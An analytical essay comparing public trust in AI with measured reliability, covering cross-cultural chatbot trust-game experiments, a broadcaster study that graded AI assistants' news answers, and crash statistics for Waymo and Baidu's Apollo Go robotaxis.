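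People who had talked to the most humanlike version entrusted almost exactly as much to the AI as people who had talked to the plainest one (p = 0.97). The p-value alone does not rule out an effect, but this comparison involved nearly 1,200 people, enough to put the average effect within about 0.11 standard deviations of zero. If the amounts people sent had a standard deviation of 30 points, for example, that would be a change of no more than about three or four points in either direction. Answers to the questions about trust showed no significant overall increase either.

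Participants did write more to the most humanlike version. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot's longer messages, which drew longer replies. People can evidently enjoy talking to a chatbot for longer without becoming more willing to trust it with money.

### Fairness and accuracy

The trust game may not measure the kind of trust that matters for a chatbot. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish performance trust, the belief that a system is reliable and capable, from moral trust, the belief that it is honest and well-intentioned. Participants in the trust game have to judge the AI's fairness by guessing whether it will share. They have no answer to check or task to delegate.

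Believing the AI was competent could even have led participants to send it less. The researchers told them that the AI, like them, was motivated to maximize its points, and in a one-round game the best way to do that is to return nothing. A participant who believed this and thought the AI was very capable should have sent it nothing, while one who expected it to imitate human manners might have sent a lot. Everett and colleagues raise a related problem, that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do, so participants may not know what to expect from them.

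*Intrinsic Honesty and Trust in AI*, the data record for another set of trust games, supports this reading. Participants trusted the AI less when it started with the same endowment as they did. Sharing with it may have seemed less fair or less necessary then, even though the AI was no less accurate.

The null result is therefore weak evidence about overreliance. To test for it, researchers would have to have the humanlike and plain chatbots give the same mixture of right and wrong answers, and see whether people followed more of the wrong ones from the humanlike version. The bilingual experiment, in which people relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, came closer to measuring overreliance.

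### Brazil and Japan

The average could hide opposite reactions in different countries. In Brazil, humanlike design increased people's stated trust in the chatbot, made them more willing to use it again and made them more likely to see it as a potential friend. In Japan, all three measures fell among people who talked to the version with a humanlike design but low sociability. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effects of humanlike design depend on culture.

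This conclusion is tentative because the 400 people in each country were split among four versions, leaving only 100 users per version. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. The changes shifted the humanlike rating, which they were designed to affect, by only about 0.32 standard deviations, and any effect on trust would probably be smaller. With groups this small, only estimates above about 0.28 standard deviations reach significance. If the true effect in Brazil were 0.1, a significant result in that direction would therefore overstate it almost threefold.

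The researchers also had nine measures of trust and engagement, and comparing three versions with the plainest one in six countries gives 162 possible tests. If humanlike design had no effect on anything, about eight of these would be significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The three Japanese results agree, but this is only weak evidence against chance, because they come from the same people. If the 100 Japanese users of that version happened to like chatbots less than the others did, all three measures would be lower.

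A significant rise in one country and a significant fall in another suggest that the effects differ, but the direct test is to compare the effects of the same version in both countries. That comparison needs even larger samples. With 100 people per version in each country, researchers could reliably detect a difference between the two countries' effects only if it were at least about 0.56 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would require nearly 800 people per version in each country.

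Schimmelpfennig and colleagues label the country results exploratory. They wrote down their sample size and main analyses before collecting the data, but an upload problem kept the plan from being formally registered in time. The lack of registration matters more for the country results, where there were many patterns to choose from, than for the overall result on trust, which went against the common prediction.

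The Japanese result is still plausible. Emojis and slang may seem odd from a chatbot that shows no warmth, and politeness in Japanese depends heavily on choosing the right level of formality. If that explains the result, it may reflect one awkward combination of features rather than Japanese attitudes to humanlike machines.

### Exploiting a cooperative machine

In other experiments, Japanese participants treated AI more like a person than Americans did. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, March 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. The American data came from *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), which found that Americans expected AI agents to be as cooperative as people but were more willing to take advantage of the AI agents.

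Each participant played one round of one game, with either a person or an AI agent. The researchers set the agent to cooperate as often as people in the same role had, so it was as reliable a partner as a human stranger. The agent had no face and did not chat. Participants read only that its developers were making it sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are.

In this version of the trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives each player 30 points, or cooperate. If the first player cooperates, the second player can either split the points equally, at 70 each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The first player should cooperate if they think the chance of a fair response is above 43% (30 ÷ 70). The second player takes no risk, because the first has already cooperated, and only decides whether to give up 30 points, worth ¥60 in Japan,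 to be fair.

Other participants played the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. Mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The table shows how many cooperated:

| | Japan, with a person | Japan, with AI | US, with a person | US, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
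| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The large difference was among second players. Americans were less than half as likely to be fair to an AI agent as to a person, a gap of 41 percentage points, compared with ten points in Japan. The difference between the countries was statistically significant in the trust game (p = 0.006) but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

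Guilt followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese players who had exploited an AI agent reported an average guilt of 2.5, compared with 0.7 among Americans. Americans reported more guilt about exploiting a person, with an average of 1.5. Guilt might explain the behavior, but the researchers measured it after the game and say they found only a correlation.

The data support the claim that exploitation of AI was weaker in Japan than in the United States, but not the claim in Karpus and colleagues' abstract that it is absent in Japan. Japanese second players were also less fair to the AI than to people, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of the size it observed there.

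The researchers also warn that they use "culture" to mean only country of residence. Language or economic circumstances could explain the difference, and two countries are too few to tell. They mention a report that people in China find it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle than one with a human driver, which is one reason not to extend the Japanese result to East Asia as a whole.

### Whether the experiments agree about Japan

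Japanese people reported low trust in AI in the global surveys, and a humanlike design seems to have lowered their trust in a chatbot further. They were also the ones who treated an AI agent fairly as second players in the trust game. Second players' fairness shows consideration for the AI rather than trust in it, because nothing the AI does afterwards can hurt them. First players do have to trust the AI, and they cooperated with it almost equally often in Japan (79%) and the United States (78%).

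First players have the same role as the participants in the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. Neither line of research gives good evidence that Japanese people in this role trust AI more or less than Americans do. Their results about Japan instead concern what people say after talking to an oddly friendly chatbot and whether they take advantage of a machine that has been generous to them.

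The experiments conflict more over why Japan might be different. Karpus and colleagues suggest that Japanese people may be more willing to believe that robots have emotions and deserve moral consideration, and some writers connect this with Buddhist and animist ideas that objects have souls. Yet Japan was among the four countries where people found GPT-4o least humanlike. People can feel guilty about cheating a machine without thinking it resembles a person, perhaps because they care about their own conduct, care about their reputation, or imagine someone who benefits from the machine's success. Karpus and colleagues also mention the last two possibilities.

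Earlier research also casts doubt on a sharp contrast between Japan and the United States. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) found that people in both countries were biased against cooperating with machines, and that the ethnicity of a machine's virtual face could reduce this bias in both. Appearance did change how people treated a machine in this study, but a face that suggests group membership is a different cue from an emoji or a friendly tone.

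### Common rules or culturally adapted ones

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues want rules on humanlike AI to take account of the use, the system's abilities and the users' culture, rather than restricting or permitting it across the board. They argue that a design which is harmless on average may still be risky for a susceptible group, and that a rule based on research in Western countries could miss that group or restrict a feature that people elsewhere find useful. In the ten-country experiment, 80% of participants said they would prefer an even more humanlike chatbot.

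The same data could also support the opposite conclusion, that a common rule is the sensible default. The average effect on trust was close to zero, the differences between countries are uncertain, and separate rules for each country are costly to write and enforce. A common rule would also avoid treating all Brazilians as credulous based on a sample of a few hundred.

The second argument is stronger on nationality. Even if the national differences are real, people within a country also differ. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that among 1,530 American adults, the youngest, aged 18 to 26, responded differently from older generations. The AI system's role may matter too. *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues,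 2026) found that people feared AI in an occupation more when the traits they saw in AI did not match those they thought the job required. A warm manner might therefore reassure people in a care home but irritate them in a tax office, whatever the country.

The near-zero average does not show that humanlike design is safe everywhere. Participants talked about food for about five minutes. They were not selected for being lonely, and none asked for medical advice or used the chatbot daily for a year. Emotional dependence would take time to develop. The finding counts against a general ban on friendly chatbots for everyday use if the ban is based solely on the concern that friendliness makes people trust them too much, but it has little bearing on companion chatbots.

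Governments have begun to regulate AI companions separately from other AI services. China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, describes China as the latest of several jurisdictions to act. The rules cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, work assistance and education, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Providers must remind users after more than two hours of continuous use and step in when they detect signs of dependency.

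These rules apply in one country, but they adapt to the kind of service and how each person uses it, without assuming how a national culture responds to emojis. Other countries could adopt the same approach and set their own time limits. They might find it easiest to agree on rules for children. In a global survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 90% of people worried about children becoming emotionally dependent on AI, while only 12.6% saw net risks in AI companionship for the elderly. This shared worry would make a common minimum standard easier to accept, though it isn't evidence of harm.

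## AI answers about the news: measured errors and public trust

The global surveys measured trust but not reliability. Researchers have measured both for AI answers about the news, though in separate studies. In May and June 2025, broadcasters in 18 countries asked four AI assistants about the news, and their journalists graded the answers. Within weeks, pollsters asked people in some of the same countries which assistants they trusted.

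### How journalists graded the answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an alliance of public broadcasters with members in 56 countries. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the EBU led with the BBC, 22 broadcasters questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Every broadcaster asked the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", which came from real searches by their audiences. Some broadcasters added questions about local news.

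A team of 271 journalists graded 3,062 answers without being told which assistant produced them. They looked for factual errors, altered quotes, claims the cited source did not support, opinions presented as facts, value judgments wrongly attributed to the broadcaster, and missing context. They counted a factual error as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

Of the 2,709 answers to the core questions, 45% had at least one significant problem, and 81% had at least a minor one. Significant problems with sources affected 31% of answers, inaccurate facts or quotes 20%, and missing context 14%. The most common significant problem was that readers could not confirm an answer from its sources, though such an answer could still be true. Some answers were plainly false. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April, and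 Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Most of the difference came from problems with sources, which were significant in 72% of Gemini's answers and no more than 24% of any other assistant's.

The design of the test may have made Gemini look worse than it is in ordinary use. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases such as "according to Radio France" but gave no link or linked to a different organization. The EBU suggests that the request, which few ordinary users would make, may have prompted this behavior. But the test also helped all four assistants, because many broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted those blocks while collecting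 the answers.

The journalists also applied the standards of public broadcasting, which are stricter than most readers'. The Dutch broadcaster NOS, for example, objected when ChatGPT described measures against climate change as "positive". Broadcasters have an interest in the outcome too, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the assistants' names helped keep the comparison between products fair, but the journalists could still be strict with all of them.

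### How quickly the error rates changed

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. By mid-2025, the share of AI answers in the BBC's results with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant inaccuracy had fallen from 31% to 25%. The true improvement may have been larger, because the first test used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones. It may also have been smaller, because the BBC and its partners had to set the second test's questions further in advance and so included fewer about fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

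By the time the EBU published its results in October 2025, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The 2025 error rates describe products that have since changed, so they are best compared with trust measured in the same year. The EBU said in a press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

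### Comparing countries

Journalists found many faults in assistants' answers about the news everywhere, but not at the same rate. Across the study's 23 sets of grades, including separate Finnish and Swedish sets from the Finnish broadcaster Yle, the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67%, and the share with a significant inaccuracy ranged from 8% to 40%. The press release omits this variation when it says that assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time "regardless of language or territory".

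Chance accounts for part of this spread, since each set contains only about 120 answers. If the true rate were 45% in every set, the highest and lowest of the 23 would still typically differ by 17 or 18 points. The actual difference was 41 points, so either the assistants performed worse for some broadcasters or some journalists graded more strictly.

The EBU warns that it did not design the study to compare countries, and it gives separate overall error rates only for the BBC. Rates for the other broadcasters would help distinguish the possible causes. Germany's ARD and ZDF graded answers to the same questions in the same language, so a large difference between them would point to the graders, or to how well assistants could use each broadcaster's website. A difference between Yle's two sets would point to language.

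Trust does not clearly vary more than these error rates do. In the Melbourne survey, trust in AI was 29 points lower in Finland than in Norway. That is one of the largest gaps in trust between countries that took part in the EBU study, and it is smaller than the 41-point spread in graded problems. But the two spreads measure different things, and their sizes do not show whether trust is lower where errors are more common. Reliability could help explain the gap in trust if the Finnish broadcaster Yle found far more errors than Norway's NRK, but not if NRK found more.

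A comparison is possible only for the United Kingdom. The trust figures below come from the Digital News Report 2026, an annual survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) gives the British figure, and The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* (2026) gives the global one. The error rates come from the EBU study.

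| | United Kingdom | All countries in each study |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust news from AI chatbots | 6% | 20% |
| Answers with any significant problem | 37% | 45% |
| Significant inaccuracy | 25% | 20% |
| Significant lack of context | 13% | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 3% | 6% |

In the BBC's results, the assistants had fewer significant problems overall than average, which makes low British trust look like a poor guide to reliability. They also had more inaccuracies, which makes that low trust look more reasonable. The BBC's figures are based on 237 answers, including some about local news, so both rates have a margin of error of about six points either way. Even if the five-point difference in accuracy is real, it is a weak explanation for British trust being less than a third of the global figure.

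Lower use of chatbots for news does not explain most of the gap either. According to The Decoder, 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of non-users. About 4% of people in the UK use chatbots for news each week, compared with 10% globally. If British users and non-users trusted chatbots as much as users and non-users do worldwide, overall trust in the UK would be about 18% (0.04 × 44 + 0.96 × 17). Lower use would then account for only about two of the 14 points.

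The size of the gap depends on the question, though. BBC research cited by the EBU found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries of information. Complete trust is too much for a system whose answers contain a significant inaccuracy a quarter of the time. That share is at least five times the 6% who trust news from chatbots. People may be more wary about news than about information in general, and the surveys took place in different years.

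### Comparing products

Comparing trust in different products avoids some of these problems, because the same people are asked about each one. It also allows the trust and error data to be closer in time. The pollster YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries between 5 June and 15 July 2025 for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025). The broadcasters had collected the AI answers between 24 May and 10 June. Both studies covered France, the UK and the US, while only the survey covered Argentina, Denmark and Japan.

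| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust it, average of six countries | 29% | 18% |
| Answers with any significant problem | 36% | 76% |
| Significant problem with sources | 24% | 72% |
| Significant factual error | 20% | 14% |
| Significant problem with quotes, in answers that had any | 11% | 20% |
| Significant lack of context | 10% | 13% |

People trusted Gemini less than ChatGPT, and it did much worse overall. But Gemini did better on factual accuracy, which is probably what most people have in mind when they say they trust an answer. The six-point difference is too large to attribute easily to chance. People who wanted a true answer and never looked at the sources therefore had slightly more reason to trust Gemini.

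Familiarity could produce the same gap in trust. ChatGPT was the most used assistant, and people who know nothing about a product are unlikely to say they trust it. Suppose 58% of people know ChatGPT well enough to have an opinion and 36% know Gemini that well. If half of each group trusts the product, the survey will show 29% trust in ChatGPT and 18% in Gemini, even though the two products are equally trusted among people who know them. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the answers of people who have used both.

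Copilot provides some evidence that familiarity affects trust. It had about as many significant problems as ChatGPT and slightly fewer factual errors (18%), yet fewer people trusted it. But it also had the most trouble with context (23%), probably because its answers were the shortest, and users may have noticed that they lacked detail.

Trust might also follow reliability after a delay. In the BBC's test of December 2024, 46% of Gemini's answers had significant inaccuracies. By mid-2025, the figure was 25%, about the same as for the other assistants. People who tried Gemini in 2024 and gave up on it would have had good reasons for their low opinion, but it would now be out of date. Failing to notice an improvement is a different failure of responsiveness from never having noticed the errors.

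The trust figures are averages across the six countries, so the order of the two products could be reversed in one of them. Even the same order in all six would be weak evidence that trust depends on error rates. With only two products, the trust and reliability rankings would match half the time by chance. The same brand is also likely to be the most familiar in many countries, which could produce the same order everywhere.

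### Whether users could notice the errors

One objection to both comparisons is that trust cannot follow errors that people don't see. The journalists had time set aside to check the answers, and some reported that a single answer could take hours. Someone who wants to know why a politician resigned will not check the answer for that long.

Reports on how often people open the sources seem to conflict. EFJ's *2026 Digital News Report* (2026), a European Federation of Journalists article about the Reuters survey, reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they often or always click through to the sources. The Decoder puts regular clicking at only 4%. Both can be right if the second figure is a share of everyone surveyed, since 42% of the 10% who use chatbots for news is about 4%. People may also overstate how often they check sources, because it sounds responsible.

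Opening a source is also not enough to check an answer. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. All four assistants sometimes cited pages that did not contain the claim, and Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT gave some made-up links. In an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. The other six included an article about a mumps outbreak. Nine links from a respected broadcaster may reassure a reader who opens none of them.

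Some errors are easy to spot, such as a wrong answer about who the pope was, but the assistants did best on questions where readers could most easily have caught a mistake. Leaving aside problems with sources, there were significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 14% of answers about where Elon Musk is from, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 46% about how Trump calculated the tariffs. People who test an assistant on things they already know will therefore tend to overestimate how well it does on things they don't.

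Users might learn little from experience about how reliable an assistant is. Suppose one assistant makes a serious factual error in 20 of every 100 answers and another in 10, and that users notice one error in ten. They would notice two errors from the first assistant and one from the second, so the assistants would seem to be right 98 and 99 times in 100. Even users whose trust exactly matched the accuracy they perceived would trust both almost completely.

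The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, as described in Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026), added Australia, Finland and Norway to the six earlier countries. Among people who used AI for news, 72% trusted the answers, as did 75% of those who used it for factual questions. These are shares of people, so they can't be compared directly with the error rates measured for AI answers. The figures may also be high because people who noticed a bad mistake stopped using the assistant. But errors seemed to put off few of the people who kept using AI.

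When Simon and colleagues asked people why they use AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% said they got more reliable information than from other sources. People who want a quick answer may accept some risk of error, in which case their reliance on AI is weak evidence of how much they trust it.

When people do notice an error in an AI answer, they may blame the news source it cites. In the BBC research, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. An assistant's mistakes could therefore lower trust in the BBC as well as, or instead of, trust in the assistant.

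The objection is therefore mostly right, and it limits what the two comparisons can tell us about culture. If trust doesn't match error rates, the reason may be that almost nobody in any country can observe them. A more revealing study would show people in several countries the same graded answers with the mistakes marked, and ask before and after how much they trust the assistant. If trust fell by about the same amount everywhere, the errors would explain the drop, but the remaining differences between countries would need another explanation.

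## Robotaxis in the United States and China, and the pace of adoption

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, are a good case for comparing trust with reliability because a crash leaves damage, injuries and reports, whereas readers rarely notice when a chatbot gets a news story wrong. Large services operate in both the United States and China, and the Melbourne survey found much higher trust in AI in China.

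### Deployment at the end of 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, reached its 14th American city in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets, but it stopped all freeway rides in November (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Most of its business is in California, where it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, a monthly record (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

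Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese internet company Baidu, is the largest robotaxi service in China. Its rivals there include WeRide, Pony.ai and Momenta, according to *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Apollo Go had reached 30 cities worldwide by October, according to 杨's article on Baidu's third-quarter results, *百度Q3财报* (2026). That number includes places where it only runs tests, such as London and Hong Kong's airport island.

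The next table compares Waymo and Apollo Go by distance. Waymo's mileage comes from its safety website, and Apollo Go's driverless distance comes from FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article about the service's return to Wuhan.

| | Waymo | Apollo Go |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless distance by about mid-2026 | 271 million miles | Over 149 million miles (240 million km) |
| Recent distance per quarter | About 50 million miles, all driverless | About 21 million miles, some with a safety driver |
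| Crash counts published alongside mileage | Yes | No |

### Crash rates in American cities

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in five metropolitan areas, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
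| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The percentages imply that Waymo cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death over a distance in which average human drivers would have had about 58.

These comparisons depend on several adjustments. About a third of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. Without that correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. Its data can't show how the cars would perform in heavy snow, since none of the cities get much of it.

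The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, used a different method and also found fewer crashes. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that robotaxi companies had reported to the federal government. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, so the researchers picked out the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the total. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas.

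IIHS's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. For all crashes, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. The San Francisco result may understate Waymo's advantage, because Teoh and colleagues compared its cars with drivers across the whole urban area, including quieter places.

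The two studies are not fully independent, because both use Waymo's mileage and companies' crash reports. Quartz (2026) notes that critics want more outside evaluations. Still, the studies' agreement on injuries is hard to dismiss, and there is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the city streets where Waymo operates.

American data are much less informative about other companies. Federal rules require robotaxi operators to report crashes but not how far their cars drive. Teoh and colleagues found that cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police, and cars from Amazon's Zoox had 10. Without mileage figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether those numbers are high or low.

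### What Baidu discloses

Baidu, by contrast, reports plenty of mileage but no crash counts. Its third-quarter results describe Apollo Go's safety record as excellent. In November, its chief executive, Robin Li, told a business summit that robotaxis had a safety record about ten times as good as that of human drivers, according to *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A tenfold advantage would mean 90% fewer crashes, which is believable because it is close to Waymo's figures. But the claim does not specify which crashes Li meant, which human drivers he was comparing them with, or whether the miles included those with a safety driver on board.

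Waymo's crash rates cannot substitute for missing data on Apollo Go, which uses different software on different streets, among drivers with different habits. Even if human drivers crashed ten times as often as robotaxis in both countries, the two services might not be equally safe, because human drivers may crash more often in one country than in the other. A fair comparison would need the number of injury crashes per driverless kilometer in each Chinese city and the human rate on the same streets.

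People in China have less published evidence about robotaxis than Americans do, yet they trust AI more. Their trust may be justified, but it can't be based on crash rates they haven't seen.

### How many miles without a death are enough

Deaths are what people fear most from a driverless car, and they are also the hardest outcome to measure. Teoh and colleagues found no report of a fatal robotaxi crash in their study period. To see how much that tells us, suppose that a system causes on average *λ* deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

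e^(−*λn*)

A clean record is reasonably compatible with any rate that would produce one at least 5% of the time. Setting the probability of a clean record equal to 0.05 gives *λn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

In 2023, there were 1.26 deaths on American roads per 100 million vehicle miles. A company must drive about 238 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.26 × 100 million) to bring the upper limit on its death rate down to that level. Waymo's 50 million miles in the IIHS study give an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate. If human driving improved to 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance would rise to about 273 million miles.

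Waymo has driven more than 238 million miles, but its safety website does not separate deaths from serious injuries. If none of its three serious crashes was fatal, the upper limit on its death rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles, just below the rate for human drivers. If one person died in each crash, the limit is 2.9. Waymo could be much safer than human drivers in either case, but only a record without deaths would rule out that it is more dangerous.

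Good systems also often fail the test, so failing it does not prove that a system is unsafe. A system exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over 238 million miles, which gives it only a 5% chance of passing. A system with a tenth of the human death rate would pass 74% of the time.

The national death rate is also an imperfect standard for city robotaxis. It includes fast rural roads, which makes human drivers look more dangerous than they are on city streets. But it can also make robotaxis look worse by comparison, because it counts deaths per mile driven by all vehicles, and many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company has to count every fatal crash that involves one of its cars. In Waymo's example, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each car has had a crash in 100 miles. Comparing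 a robotaxi fleet's crash rate with the first figure would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

Less severe outcomes can be compared after fewer miles. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a system with no such crashes would need about 14 million miles to show that it was no worse. Waymo had three serious crashes in 271 million miles, which puts the upper limit of the estimate for its rate at about 0.03 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate.

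Passengers can't learn any of this from their own rides. Someone who takes two five-mile trips a week travels 520 miles a year. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, that person would be in an injury crash about once every 500 years, and at Waymo's rate about once every 2,900 years, so both would feel safe. People have to depend on someone else's count of crashes, as they do with errors in AI answers about the news.

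### Trust before and after a ride

People in China were more positive about self-driving cars than people in the United States even before robotaxis were available to the public. In *Public Opinion about Self-Driving Vehicles in China, India, Japan, the U.S., the U.K., and Australia* (2014), Schoettle and Sivak found that 87% of respondents in China had a positive general opinion of such vehicles, compared with 56% in the United States, 52% in the United Kingdom and 43% in Japan. None of these countries had a public robotaxi service at the time, so the gap could not have come from differences in how well the services worked.

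China, the United States and Japan rank in the same order in the Melbourne survey of trust in AI, ten years later. Culture could explain why the order lasted, but so could lasting differences in circumstances. Chinese incomes rose quickly in the decades before 2014, and people who have seen new technology improve their lives may expect the next technology to do the same. The 2014 survey also used online respondents, who are less representative of the population in poorer countries.

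Riding in a robotaxi might narrow such a gap, but comparing riders with non-riders is a poor test of this, because people who already trust robotaxis may be more likely to ride in them. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people trust robotaxis, and that 150 of them take a ride, along with 35 of the other 700. Even if nobody changes their mind, 81% of riders (150 of 185) will trust robotaxis, compared with 18% of non-riders (150 of 815). Researchers who found this 63-point gap in a survey could easily conclude that riding had caused it.

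A fairer test would offer free robotaxi rides to randomly chosen residents of an American and a Chinese city, and survey everyone before and after, including people who received no offer. This would show whether a ride raises trust by the same amount in both places, but not whether the extra trust was justified, because a smooth five-mile trip is almost as likely in a system with twice the human crash rate as in one with a tenth of it.

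### Reactions to failures

Publicized failures seem to affect trust more than uneventful miles do. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Surveys by the American Automobile Association found that the share of American drivers who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018.

A reaction of this size to one death can be rational. If a company has driven only 3 million miles, a single death is a strong sign that something is wrong, because human drivers would have less than a 4% chance of causing a death over that distance. After 271 million miles, one death would not be such a sign, because human drivers would cause three or four. People who hear about a death but not the distance driven cannot tell which situation they are in.

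In October 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, and the robotaxi dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programs. But Cruise was also accused of dishonesty, which is a reason to distrust a company even if its cars rarely crash.

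Passengers have so far kept using Waymo despite its own failures. In May 2026 its cars drove into construction zones on freeways, and the company stopped freeway rides and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. Federal investigators are also examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries. Hubbard describes the summer as sluggish for Waymo in California, but September was its busiest month there, so any loss of confidence in May did not reduce demand for long.

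These ride counts measure reliance, and only among people who use the service. They also depend on prices, the number of cars and the area covered. The summer may have been slow because journeys were longer while the freeways were off limits, and ridership may have recovered because freeway access returned in late July. Residents who never ride could have become more hostile over the same months without affecting the total.

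The largest recent failure in China took place in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. About 80 to 100 Apollo Go cars stalled in traffic, as 凤凰网 reports in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). Cars behind ran into them. Some passengers spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before police got them out, because the emergency button and the phone in the car brought no help. Police said nobody was injured, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

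Ride counts can't show how this affected trust, because Apollo Go withdrew from the whole city the next day. When it returned in August, it served only some outlying districts. FintecDaily reported that users in one district got rides without trouble, while orders in another went unanswered because there weren't enough cars. At least some residents were evidently willing to ride again, but the shortage of cars makes it unclear how many.

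### How regulators stop and restart services

The United States has no national permit for robotaxis, so each state decides whether to allow them, and some decide road by road. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure near San Francisco, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an imminent hazard and banned it from 11 November, but let the cars continue on other roads. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars detect and respond properly to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

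China's response to the Wuhan failure was broader. Authorities suspended robotaxi authorizations for several months and had resumed them by late July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). In June, the drafters of a mandatory national safety standard finished a version that requires cars to handle a lost connection without relying on remote staff. 凤凰网 attributes the Wuhan failure to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's servers.

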